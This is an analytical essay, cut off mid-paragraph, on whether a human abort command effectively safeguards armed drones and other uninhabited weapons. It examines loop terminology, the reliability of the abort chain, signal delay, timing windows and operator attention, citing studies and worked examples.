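# Is a human abort command an effective safeguard for uninhabited military vehicles?

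## What is an abort command, and what would make it effective?

An abort command is a person's order to stop an attack or a vehicle after the action has begun. It matters most for weapons with nobody aboard. Armed forces often answer critics of armed drones and robot vehicles by saying that a person can always call off the attack. That may be true of only some weapons, and it may stop being true during a weapon's flight.

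An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine, ground vehicle or loitering munition that carries no person. A loitering munition flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself when it hits one. "Unmanned" is more common, but Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) preferred "uninhabited" because women serve as well as men. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO task group of seven countries, they added that no such system is truly uninhabited, since operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion".

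At that time the vehicles mostly gathered information, but they now do much of the killing in at least one large war. Ukrainian officials credit drones with more than 80 percent of the enemy targets destroyed in Ukraine by the end of 2025, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an analysis on the national security news site The Cipher Brief. A one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days straight while operators steered them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours.

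The person who first sees that an attack is going wrong is often not the person at the controls. In close air support, where aircraft strike near friendly troops, any participant can call "abort" three times over the radio, or use a code agreed beforehand, and the attacking pilot breaks off. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes this procedure and notes that the aircraft waiting overhead may include MQ-9 Reapers, large drones that crews fly from the ground. A soldier's abort call reaches the Reaper's crew, who must then send a command to the aircraft over the data link. Once the aircraft has released its weapon, an abort command must reach the weapon itself, and many weapons carry no receiver. A loitering munition is both vehicle and weapon, so a single link serves for both while it lasts.

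### Five acts with one name

People use "abort" for several different acts, and a claim about one of them is easily taken for a claim about another.

| Act | What the person does | If no message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding approval | Declines to authorize an attack that needs authorization | No attack takes place |
| Vetoing a planned attack | Calls off an attack that would otherwise go ahead | The attack goes ahead |
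| Diverting a weapon in flight | Steers the weapon away from its target, or destroys it in the air | The weapon flies on to its target |
| Ordering a cease-fire | Tells a unit or a group of systems to stop firing | Firing continues |
| Disabling the vehicle | Grounds or destroys the vehicle, or switches off its weapons | The vehicle carries on with its program |

The right-hand column matters most. If no message arrives, the people near the target are protected only when the system is waiting for approval. In the other four rows, someone has to get a message through, so a dead radio or a distracted operator has the same result as a decision to attack. Disabling the vehicle is a partial exception, because some flight termination systems (separate equipment that destroys or grounds a vehicle) also act without a command when the vehicle breaks a set limit.

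US forces have long used separate radio words for some of these acts. Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002), a vocabulary that the US services share, defines ABORT as the general call to cease an action, attack or mission. CLEARED HOT authorizes a pilot to release weapons, and CONTINUE DRY instructs the pilot to carry on without that authority. Among the fire control orders, CEASE ENGAGEMENT stops a unit's firing sequence against a particular target, and CEASE FIRE stops its firing, but both let missiles already in flight continue to intercept. Only HOLD FIRE, an emergency order, includes destroying missiles in flight. An officer who orders a cease-fire because a missile is chasing a friendly aircraft has therefore not ordered the missile destroyed. These definitions date from 2002; the current edition is Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service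 Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025).

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate sorts weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only if a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no one can approve or stop the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used these three categories but counted an on-the-loop weapon as effectively out of the loop if supervision was very limited. It cited a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favored lethal autonomous robots but held that a human override would not be effective if the operator were a mere rubber stamp.

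The Pentagon draws its lines elsewhere, by asking who selects the target. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy directive on the subject, has three relevant definitions:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
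- An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The last definition has a deadline in it. A stop button that works one second too late does not meet it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on a law and policy site, matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. (US policy does not in fact require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite such a rule, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out.)

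The match is rough because the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves once an operator has picked the target and launched. A human was in the loop because a person approved the attack, yet nobody may be able to call the missile back. "In the loop" describes how an attack starts. Once the operator has approved it, the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, which is the definition of a human on the loop. An abort of an attack already under way is therefore always a veto, even if the manufacturer advertises the system as human in the loop. If the weapon can no longer receive or act on the veto, the human is out of the loop for the rest of that flight.

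Real weapons move between these states. Just Security reports that operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, but had to give up control at the final dive. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has identified a possible target. In the table's terms, that "abort" is a withheld approval, which is a stronger safeguard than the marketing phrase suggests. It still leaves open what the operator can do after approving an attack. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, a drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path even after losing the pilot's radio signal. The operator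 can no longer call off a drone that has lost its signal, even though a human chose its target.

Human control can differ between a weapon's functions, so it helps to assess each one separately. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes at least four: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself but does not choose its target. A Samsung sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but a human is involved in its other functions. The paper also separates direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in the machine's performance because of how engineers designed and tested it. An abort command is a form of direct control. Good testing of the machine may make the command less necessary, but it cannot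 ensure that the command will work.

### The chain that has to hold

An abort command stops a wrongful attack only if every step in a sequence succeeds. The operator must see the sign of a problem, understand what it means, decide to abort and send the command. The vehicle must then receive the command while it can still comply.

The Pentagon's definition of "failure" in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon covers many of the ways these steps can fail. It includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attack, jamming, spoofing and decoys, among other causes. A decoy can mislead the operator. A coding error may leave a vehicle unable to carry out a command it has received. Jamming can cut off the picture the operator needs and then block the order. In 2006, Draper and colleagues warned that an operator who sees the scene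 through a narrow camera view, over a low-capacity link, may decide badly, and that when the link fails the operator can neither recognize an unexpected situation nor react to it. Signal delay also leaves less time to abort.

The chance that the whole chain holds is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stop) = P(see) × P(understand | see) × P(decide | understand) × P(send | decide) × P(receive | send) × P(comply | receive)

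The vertical bar means "given that". Each term assumes that the attack is wrongful and that all earlier steps have succeeded. "Comply" means that the vehicle stops or turns away before it does the harm.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the six steps form four stages. Suppose that operators see the sign of trouble in 0.9 of wrongful attacks. Having seen it, they understand it and decide to abort in 0.8 of cases. Having decided, they send a command that reaches the vehicle in 0.8. The vehicle, having received the command, can still comply in 0.9. Then

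0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.52

to two decimal places. Of 100 wrongful attacks, operators notice 90 and decide to stop 72. The command reaches the vehicle in about 58 and succeeds in about 52. The other 48 attacks go ahead, although no stage in the chain looks especially bad on its own. A perfect radio link would raise the result only to 0.65, because the losses at the other stages would remain. The chain as a whole can never be more reliable than its weakest stage.

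The words "given that" matter because failures at different stages can share a cause, in which case multiplying the results of separate tests can give the wrong figure. Suppose (again an invented case) that jamming is present in 20 percent of attacks and, whenever present, blocks both the video and the command. Separate tests of the video and the command link would each give 0.8, and multiplying them would give 0.64. But both failures occur in the same attacks, so the true figure for these two stages is 0.8, and separate testing in this case makes the abort look less effective than it is.

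Delay usually makes an abort less likely to succeed. If an operator needs several seconds to understand the picture, the vehicle has several seconds less to turn. A vehicle that carries out 90 percent of prompt commands may carry out far fewer of the late ones that worried people actually send. If an engineer on a test range presses the button at a preset moment, the test measures only the last two or three steps of an abort, under favorable conditions. It gives no evidence about whether an operator in combat would have pressed the button at all.

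### Two ways to be wrong

An abort command is an effective safeguard only if operators use it to stop wrongful attacks without also stopping all the others. An operator who aborted every attack would stop every wrongful one that the communications link and the available time allowed, but would make the weapon useless. In its definition of failure, the Department of Defense likewise states that reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

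An abort command is therefore effective to the extent that it keeps wrongful attacks from going ahead without leading operators to stop too many rightful ones. A wrongful attack here means roughly what the Pentagon calls an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, or with unacceptable harm to others nearby. I also include any attack that the law forbids, whatever the commander intended.

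The second error can also kill people. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is meant to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, requiring individual approval can lead to more civilian and military deaths than using a supervised system that fires within fractions of a second. The article gives no casualty figures for the comparison, and it concerns approvals rather than aborts, but the same reasoning applies because mistakenly vetoing an interceptor lets a drone through.

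How the two errors trade off depends on how common wrongful attacks are. Take 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrongful, and keep the invented success rate of 0.52. The operators stop about 10 of the 20. If they also stop 5 percent of the 980 rightful attacks by mistake, they lose 49 of those. That is nearly five rightful attacks lost for each wrongful one prevented. In general, write w for the share of attacks that are wrongful, s for the chance of stopping a wrongful attack and f for the chance of stopping a rightful one. Let H be the harm that a wrongful attack does and L the loss from stopping a rightful one. The average gain per attack from having the abort is then

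w × s × H − (1 − w) × f × L

With the numbers above, the gain is positive only if H is at least about 4.7 times L. This condition is easily met when the wrongful attack would kill a family and the rightful one would destroy an empty truck that another drone can hit tomorrow. It may well not be met when a ship is under missile attack.

Armed forces cannot judge how effective an abort command is from the number of aborts alone. Knowing that ten attacks were aborted does not show how many wrongful attacks went ahead, or whether the ten would have been wrongful. Investigators have to establish afterwards what was actually at each target, including in attacks that nobody questioned.

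### Preventing harm and assigning responsibility

People who argue about human control often conflate two purposes. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) notes that some legal frameworks treat control as a threshold for liability and others treat it as an obligation to prevent harm. An abort command can help establish liability without preventing harm. For example, if an operator had two seconds to act and did nothing, an inquiry can still name the operator as responsible, even though the command did not protect the people at the target.

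In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that it would be difficult, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable for the unlawful acts of a fully autonomous weapon, and that nobody could punish the robot. A supervisor with a stop button is an obvious person to blame instead, but if the chain above gave that supervisor a one in twenty chance of stopping the attack, blaming the supervisor is no fairer than blaming the programmer. Even a supervisor with full control of the button may use it with little thought. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

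Conversely, a vehicle that turns away automatically when it leaves a permitted area may prevent a death without anyone deciding anything at that moment. Responsibility then lies with whoever set the area and sent the vehicle out. Draper and colleagues took that view of delegation in general, holding that people may hand tasks to the machine but keep the authority and accountability for doing so. The Cipher Brief goes further and argues that accountability cannot rest on the operator's "final click under fire", so commanders should record their intentions when they design and configure the system.

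## How much time is there to abort, and how much of it does signal delay use?

The whole chain, from the operator seeing a problem to the vehicle complying, must finish before the weapon strikes. As a condition on time, that is

t_down + t_notice + t_decide + t_up + t_response < T

T is the time left before impact when the first sign of trouble appears at the target. The sign takes t_down to reach the operator's screen. The operator takes t_notice to register and understand it, and t_decide to choose to stop the attack. The command takes t_up to reach the vehicle, and the vehicle or weapon needs t_response to turn far enough away. Most complaints about remote control concern signal delay, which is only t_down plus t_up.

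T is the time from the first sign to impact, so it is 20 seconds if a child walks into view 20 seconds before impact, but only 4 seconds if the child appears 4 seconds before. The same command over the same link can therefore work early in a weapon's flight and be useless near the end. The operator must press the button at least t_up + t_response before impact. The abort window runs from the first sign to that deadline, and within it the operator must receive the picture, notice the sign and decide.

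### A missile from a satellite-controlled drone

Predator and Reaper drones fire the Hellfire, a missile that homes in on a laser spot. The crew's sensor operator holds the spot on the target until impact. *Cleared hot*, a US Air Force article by Thompson, describes two ways to stop such an attack. Before release, the controller on the ground can call an abort, and the crew does not fire. Identifying and striking a target takes between a few minutes and several hours, so there is usually time to tell the crew about a doubt that arises at this stage. After release, the sensor operator can move the laser spot to a place where the explosion will harm nobody, and the missile follows it.

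The second method has worked in combat. The BBC's *How "shift cold" works* reproduces a US Department of Defense account of an attack on an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi, Syria, on 9 September 2015. A motorcycle approached after the drone had released its weapon, and the crew steered the weapon into an empty field.

How long does a crew have? Clausen, in *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb*, recounts a Predator attack on an armored vehicle that was heading for friendly troops. The crew called "25 seconds" between launch and impact. With that flight time, the condition needs four more numbers:

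- **Signal delay:** one second in each direction. This is the top of the range that Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives for control beyond line of sight.
- **Noticing and deciding:** three seconds together. This is an assumption, and probably a generous one, since pilots take 3.3 seconds on average just to begin answering a controller's turn instruction, according to a study that Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues cite in *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay*.
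- **Response:** five seconds, also an assumption. A missile that can accelerate sideways at a needs about √(2d/a) seconds to shift its point of impact by a distance d. For 100 meters at twice the acceleration of gravity, that comes to 3.2 seconds. The rest allows the operator to slide the spot without the missile losing it.

The last useful moment to press is then 25 − 1 − 5 = 19 seconds after launch, or 6 seconds before impact. The picture on the screen is a second old, so the operator has to press by the time it shows the missile 7 seconds from impact.

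The sign must appear earlier still, by 19 − 3 − 1 = 15 seconds after launch. This abort cannot save anyone who first comes into view in the last 10 seconds. Signal delay takes up 2 of those 10 seconds, the operator 3 and the missile 5. If a sign is equally likely to appear at any moment of the flight, it comes early enough in 60 percent of cases. Without signal delay, the figure would be 68 percent.

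By these limits, an American drone attack in Kabul on 29 August 2021 left too little time to abort. The missile took about 30 seconds to reach a parked car, and three children approached the car in that time, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, reports that the CIA warned about civilians only after the launch, seconds before impact. A warning from another organization adds a further delay, because somebody has to pass it on to the crew. The general in charge told reporters that the strike team had watched the car for about eight hours, according to U.S. Central Command (2021). The team could have used those hours to decide against launching, but they gave it no extra time to respond to a sign of civilians that appeared after the launch.

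Flight time also affects how much harm a mistaken abort can do. The pilot in Clausen's account estimated that if the missile had not hit the armored vehicle, the vehicle would have reached the troops about a minute later. Had the crew diverted the missile at the last moment, they would have had roughly that minute to hit a moving target with a second missile, which would have spent 25 seconds in flight. They may well have been able to do this, but more than 800 people were in the vehicle's path.

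### Shorter ranges and faster targets

The next table repeats the calculation for two other weapons. Apart from the Hellfire's flight time and signal delay, the inputs are illustrative assumptions. One weapon is a small attack drone 300 meters from its target, flying at 30 meters per second and controlled over a direct radio link. It needs 1.5 seconds to swerve about 10 meters. The other is an interceptor that a ship has fired at an approaching aircraft 10 kilometers away. The interceptor flies at 900 meters per second and the aircraft at 300, so they meet after 8.3 seconds. The operator is aboard the ship, so signal delay is negligible, and a destruct command takes half a second to work.

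| | Hellfire, satellite link | Small attack drone | Ship's interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to impact at the start | 25 s | 10 s | 8.3 s |
| Signal delay, both ways | 2 s | 0.1 s | about 0 |
| Noticing and deciding | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Response | 5 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Last useful press, before impact | 6 s | 1.55 s | 0.5 s |
| Latest useful sign, before impact | 10 s | 4.6 s | 3.5 s |

The small drone covers 138 meters in 4.6 seconds. An operator who cannot tell a farmer from a soldier until the drone is 100 meters away therefore cannot stop it in time, however fast the radio is, so the camera's resolution matters more here than the link. If the drone flew at 60 meters per second instead, the sign would have to appear at least 276 meters out, almost at the start of the run. The operator also has less time if the drone locks on to its target and accepts no further commands. With a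 lock at 200 meters, a command would have to arrive within the first 3.3 seconds of the run. Since the operator takes 3 seconds and the link takes 0.1, the sign would have to appear in the first 0.2 seconds.

Signal delay matters least in air defense, where time is often shortest. For a ship's operators to abort in time, a sign that the approaching aircraft is friendly must appear within 4.8 seconds of launch. If the target is approaching at 900 meters per second, the interceptor flies for only 5.6 seconds and the sign must appear within 2.1. The operators must also give the right order, which in the US vocabulary is HOLD FIRE. They cannot recall a gun's shells, which reach a target 1.5 kilometers away in little more than a second, so a stop order only limits how many more the gun fires. The same calculation applies to air defense on land, though a radio link between the command post and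 the launcher may add a fraction of a second of delay.

Here a mistaken abort can be fatal. Suppose the approaching object is a missile aimed at the ship, and an operator destroys the interceptor 5 seconds after launch. At 300 meters per second, the missile would take another 28 seconds to arrive, which leaves time for a second shot, but at 900 meters per second it would take only 6 seconds.

### Where the delay comes from

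A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator because it orbits at an altitude of 35,786 kilometers. A radio signal, traveling at the speed of light, takes 0.119 seconds to climb that far and another 0.119 seconds to come down. Because of this distance, a picture from the drone takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the ground station, and a command takes at least another 0.24 seconds to go back, whatever equipment is used.

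Distance is often the smaller part of the delay. Hayashi and colleagues cite estimates by RTCA, a US aviation standards body, that a drone's control link can achieve a one-way delay of 0.72 seconds through a geostationary satellite and 0.226 seconds through a ground network. Light covers 100 kilometers in about 0.0003 seconds, so nearly all of the ground delay comes from the equipment that encodes, encrypts, relays and decodes the signal. Video also puts far more load on the link than a short command does. Dougherty, Hill and Moore (2002), in *Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena*, warn that an overloaded link can slow down or fail, and they model longer delays for pictures coming down than for commands going up. The early Predator's satellite link was slower than any of these estimates. Draper and Ruff, in *Multi-Sensory Displays and Visualization Techniques Supporting the Control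 of Unmanned Air Vehicles*, give its delay between command and response as "on the order of several seconds".

Signals travel a much shorter distance when relayed by satellites in lower orbits. In *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM*, Barua (2026) gives a one-way travel time of 0.005 to 0.02 seconds for low orbits and 0.07 to 0.13 seconds for medium ones. Barua assumes that the complete round trip takes 0.08 seconds over a low-orbit link and 0.6 seconds over a geostationary one.

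| Link | One-way delay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground radio network | 0.23 s | Whole control link, estimated (Hayashi and colleagues) |
| Low-orbit satellite | 0.005–0.02 s | Signal travel only (Barua) |
| Low-orbit satellite | 0.04 s | Half of an assumed round trip (Barua) |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.24 s | Signal travel only (Dougherty and colleagues) |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.72 s | Whole control link, estimated (Hayashi and colleagues) |
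| Drone control beyond line of sight | 0.25–1.0 s | Typical range (Thirtyacre) |
| Sound under water | 0.67 s per kilometer | Signal travel only |

These are mostly estimates, because armed forces rarely publish the delays of their own links. Dougherty and colleagues noted in 2002 that they had no actual latency data from armed drones.

Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so operators of submerged vehicles have to use sound if they have no cable. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 meters per second, so a command takes as long to cross 360 meters of sea as it takes to reach a geostationary satellite and come back down. If the vehicle is 5 kilometers away, the signal alone takes 3.3 seconds each way. But undersea weapons are slow. One that travels at 25 meters per second takes 200 seconds to cover 5 kilometers, and the signal's round trip takes only about 3 percent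 of that time. The greater difficulty is that an acoustic link carries very little data, so the operator may have no picture in which to notice a mistake.

### Why delay harms steering more than stopping

The best evidence on how delay affects combat flying comes from an experiment by Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel. He had 29 fighter pilots, all current within the previous five years, each fly 12 one-against-one dogfights in a virtual-reality simulator, for a total of 348 fights. The simulator added a round-trip delay of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 seconds between the pilot's input and the response. Each pilot flew one high-speed and one low-speed fight at each delay, without knowing which delay was in force. High-speed fights began with the aircraft 3.5 nautical miles apart, flying at each other at 450 knots. Low-speed fights began with the aircraft side by side, 2,000 feet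 apart, at 250 knots. A computer flew the opponent at its expert setting.

The score measured position near the end of the fight, from 1 for a pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it to −1 for a pilot directly in front. *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (Thirtyacre, 2021) reports that the average score in high-speed fights fell from .539 with no delay to .133 with a 1.25-second delay, and in low-speed fights from .659 to .189. The decline was steady at low speed, but at high speed the scores barely differed between delays of 0.5 and 1.0 seconds and then dropped sharply.

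The averages stayed above zero partly because Thirtyacre had given the pilots a better aircraft. Their aircraft pulled up to 11 times the force of gravity, whereas the opponent's never exceeded 7.3. He calculates that between evenly matched aircraft, whose scores would otherwise be near zero, a delay of 1.25 seconds would lower the high-speed score to about −0.4, and the delayed pilot would probably lose the fight. By RTCA's estimate, the round-trip delay over a geostationary link is longer still, at 1.44 seconds.

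The pilots often knew where they wanted to point the aircraft but rolled past the mark or stopped short of it. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, their speed also swung widely because the throttle and speed brakes responded late. Navy operators had run into the same trouble in simulated landings of the Pioneer and the Predator. Engineers added delay to the controls to find out how much would make operators lose control of the aircraft, and the operators crashed hundreds of times, according to Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing*. One operator, David Lampe, said that when the aircraft did not respond he put in more control, and then "it all catches up and I overcorrect the other way". For comparison, the pilot of an F/A-18 fighter perceives the result of a control movement in less than a tenth of a second.

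A simple model shows why this happens. Let e be the error in the aircraft's direction, and suppose that the pilot corrects at a rate proportional to the error on the screen, which is τ seconds old:

de/dt = −k × e(t − τ)

The constant k measures how hard the pilot corrects, and τ is the delay. The error dies away only if k × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Above that limit, each correction arrives after the aircraft has overshot, and the swings grow. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, k must stay below about 6.3 per second, and with 1.25 seconds it must stay below about 1.26. A pilot with five times the delay can correct only one-fifth as hard, which is too gentle against an opponent who keeps turning.

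A stop command has no such loop, because the operator sends one message and does not need to see its effect before choosing the next. The delay is therefore added to the total time only once. The 1.25-second delay that left pilots in much worse positions in the dogfights would use 5 percent of a 25-second missile flight.

Diverting a Hellfire falls between stopping and steering, because the operator has to move a laser spot while watching delayed video. Dougherty and colleagues modeled a related task, in which an operator points a drone's laser at a moving vehicle, and found that the average miss grew in proportion to both the delay and the vehicle's speed. At the highest speed in their model, 50 feet per second, a vehicle travels 22 meters during a 1.44-second round trip. An onboard tracker can remove much of this error by keeping the spot on the vehicle. For an abort, the missile only needs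 to hit an empty place. Near Shaddadi there was a field, where an error of 20 meters would hardly have mattered. In a dense district like the one in Kabul, the crew might not find such a place within the missile's reach.

Engineers can make steering easier by predicting the aircraft's motion. Thurling (2000), in *Improving UAV Handling Qualities Using Time Delay Compensation*, tested a display that calculated how the drone would respond to the pilot's inputs and showed the result before the delayed picture arrived. In flight tests, the display doubled the delay that pilots could tolerate but did not help them follow the target line more accurately. Later improvements did so in simulation. The method works by calculating the effect of commands the pilot has just given. It cannot predict that a motorcycle is about to come around the corner, so it cannot recover the time that an abort loses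 to signal delay.

### Delay in a spoken abort

Delay can also slow a soldier's abort call to the drone's crew. Hayashi and colleagues at NASA studied how delay affects radio conversations in civil aviation. Eight retired air traffic controllers and eight remote pilots handled a simulated cargo drone in busy airspace near Oakland, California, with one-way voice delays of 0.4, 0.9 and 2 seconds. The team did not delay the aircraft's controls.

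With a 2-second delay, people more often started transmitting at the same time, which can block one message or both. The drone also came close enough to other aircraft to trigger more serious warnings. The controllers' workload rose only when the 2-second delay coincided with heavy traffic. A normal satellite delay of 0.9 seconds therefore seems tolerable for routine talk, but an abort call is likely to come when several people are speaking urgently. If another transmission blocks the call, the caller loses the delay plus the time it takes to notice and call again. The practice of saying "abort" three times presumably helps, since one may get through.

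### What newer satellite links change

In December 2022 General Atomics and the US Air National Guard flew one of the company's Reaper drones, controlling it through low-orbit satellites. General Atomics' *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* (2023) describes the reduction in latency as significant, without giving a figure, and calls the link usable in all phases of flight. Four months later the company used a low-orbit link in air combat maneuvers with its MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone. Artificial intelligence flew the aircraft, and staff used the link to retrain and reload the software during the flight, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flies MQ-20 Avenger autonomously using LEO SATCOM datalink* (2023).

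Switching from a geostationary to a low-orbit satellite link greatly raises the safe speed of a drone steered by hand. Barua calculates the highest safe speed as the distance in which the drone must react, divided by the sum of the link's round-trip time and the operator's reaction time. He assumes a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, which is how long a pilot takes to correct a course by reflex. With a reaction distance of 30 meters, the limit is about 35 meters per second over a geostationary link and 91 over a low-orbit one. If the operator instead needs 3 seconds to understand a scene and decide, the limits fall to 8.3 and 9.7 meters per second, and the low-orbit link raises the safe speed by only 17 percent.

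Low-orbit satellites cross the sky quickly, so the connection has to pass from one to the next, and each handover can cause a brief jump in delay. Barua estimates, again from assumed figures, a 2.3 percent chance that such a jump uses up the safety margin of a drone flying at 25 meters per second in a disaster area. His target is one in a million per flight hour. These jumps are a problem for an operator steering between buildings, but they hardly matter when there are several seconds to spare for a single stop command, provided that the link does not drop out.

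In the Hellfire example, if Barua's low-orbit figure replaced the one-second delays, a warning sign could appear as late as 16.9 seconds after launch, instead of 15, and still leave time to abort. If the missile had its own radio receiver and a destruct charge that worked in half a second, the sign could appear as late as 19.5 seconds after launch, even with the original satellite delays.

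## How quickly and reliably do operators notice that they should abort?

The Hellfire, attack-drone and interceptor examples allowed three seconds for the operator to notice a problem and decide to stop. That is plausible for someone already watching the right screen and half expecting trouble. Someone looking at another screen will need longer, and may not notice the problem at all.

### Reacting and noticing

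Most people can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on if they are waiting for the light and have already decided how to respond. Operators seldom have these advantages when they need to abort. An operator might have to recognize, without warning, that the figure beside a truck is a child, after watching a screen for hours on which nearly everything looked normal.

Operators need situation awareness to notice that they should abort. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) defines it in the usual way, with three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. Fast reflexes do not help much with any of them. According to the paper, an operator who has lost situation awareness may take anywhere from seconds to minutes to recognize that a vehicle needs attention.

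The next table shows how such delays affect the three examples. Each percentage is the share of warning signs that appear early enough for a successful abort, assuming a sign is equally likely to appear at any moment of the flight. Only the operator's time changes, while signal delay and the weapon's response keep their earlier values.

| Time to notice and decide | Hellfire, satellite link | Small attack drone | Ship's interceptor |
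|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 71% | 82% | 91% |
| 3 s | 60% | 54% | 58% |
| 6 s | 48% | 24% | 22% |
| 10 s | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 17 s | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Each extra second taken to notice the need to abort lowers the chance of aborting in time by 4 percentage points for the Hellfire crew, 10 for the drone operator and 12 for the ship's crew, until it reaches zero. Noticing two seconds later therefore lowers the Hellfire crew's chance as much as the satellite link's delay does.

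The last row comes from *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on moral responsibility in drone oversight. Participants watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. When a critical situation arose, a sound signalled that the decision was passing to them. The video stopped ten seconds later, and they had up to seven more seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. The researchers set these limits, so the 17 seconds do not measure how long people need. But they meant the task to involve time pressure, and they allowed more time than an operator would have left during most of the missile's flight. A sound also alerted participants to the problem.

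Researchers have often timed a similar handover in automated cars. In simulators, drivers who hear an alarm usually take back control in about two to four seconds. Individual times range from under one second to more than 20, and they tend to be longer when the driver is holding a phone or the situation does not seem urgent. Some of this applies to weapon operators too, because people return to a task more slowly when their attention is elsewhere and sooner when an alarm sounds. The driver's job is easier in some ways, since the driver sits inside the scene, sees the road without signal delay, and does not have to work out whether a distant figure is a soldier or a farmer. But the driver must resume continuous steering, while an operator may need only to press a button to abort. The biggest difference is that a car can sound an alarm when its sensors fail or the road markings end, whereas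 a weapon that has misclassified a farmer as a soldier will probably give no warning, because its software has detected no error.

Operators may wait to intervene even after they notice a problem. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a robot that explored a building by itself. One said they had waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Experienced participants also tended to give the robot more time before stepping in. Waiting is sensible with a slow robot that can do no harm while it is stuck, but an operator with the same habit would often use up an armed drone's whole abort window.

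### Attention over a long watch

People get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. In laboratory tests, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, according to earlier research summarized in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019). The paper examines whether the decline also happens when the operator has several different tasks, as a drone operator would.

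In one experiment, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the task closest to an abort decision, the student looked at a still image of two to seven tanks, some friendly and some hostile, which differed slightly in shape and barrel length. Software had marked the tanks it classified as hostile. The student had 20 seconds to authorize or refuse the strike, and saw about 60 of these images over the two hours. The software's recommendations were right 86.7 percent of the time for about half the students and 60 percent of the time for the rest.

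With the less reliable software, accuracy held fairly steady for 45 minutes and then fell for an hour. It was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes, about two standard deviations below its starting level, which is a very large drop. With the more reliable software, accuracy in the worst 15 minutes was about one standard deviation below its starting level. Students also let more images time out unexamined after the first 45 minutes. Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes in both groups, probably because the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. So the decline was partly due to motivation, since students who were only tired would not have recovered while still working.

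These students were civilians with an hour's training, and trained crews may well hold up better. But the students had something to respond to about twice a minute, counting the tank images and all their other tasks, whereas a person supervising a weapon in case it goes wrong may have nothing to do for hours.

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, set out to create a situation closer to that one. Predator crews work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of the time watching and waiting, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, in which Hart's supervisor, Mary Cummings, calls such work "babysitting the automation". Hart had 39 people supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours on a mission to find, track and destroy targets. Software failures left complete data for 30 of them, of whom 43 percent had military experience. They sat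 three to a room with snacks, magazines, their phones and the internet. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. Only one new target could be found each hour, and participants had to make a decision about the software's plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

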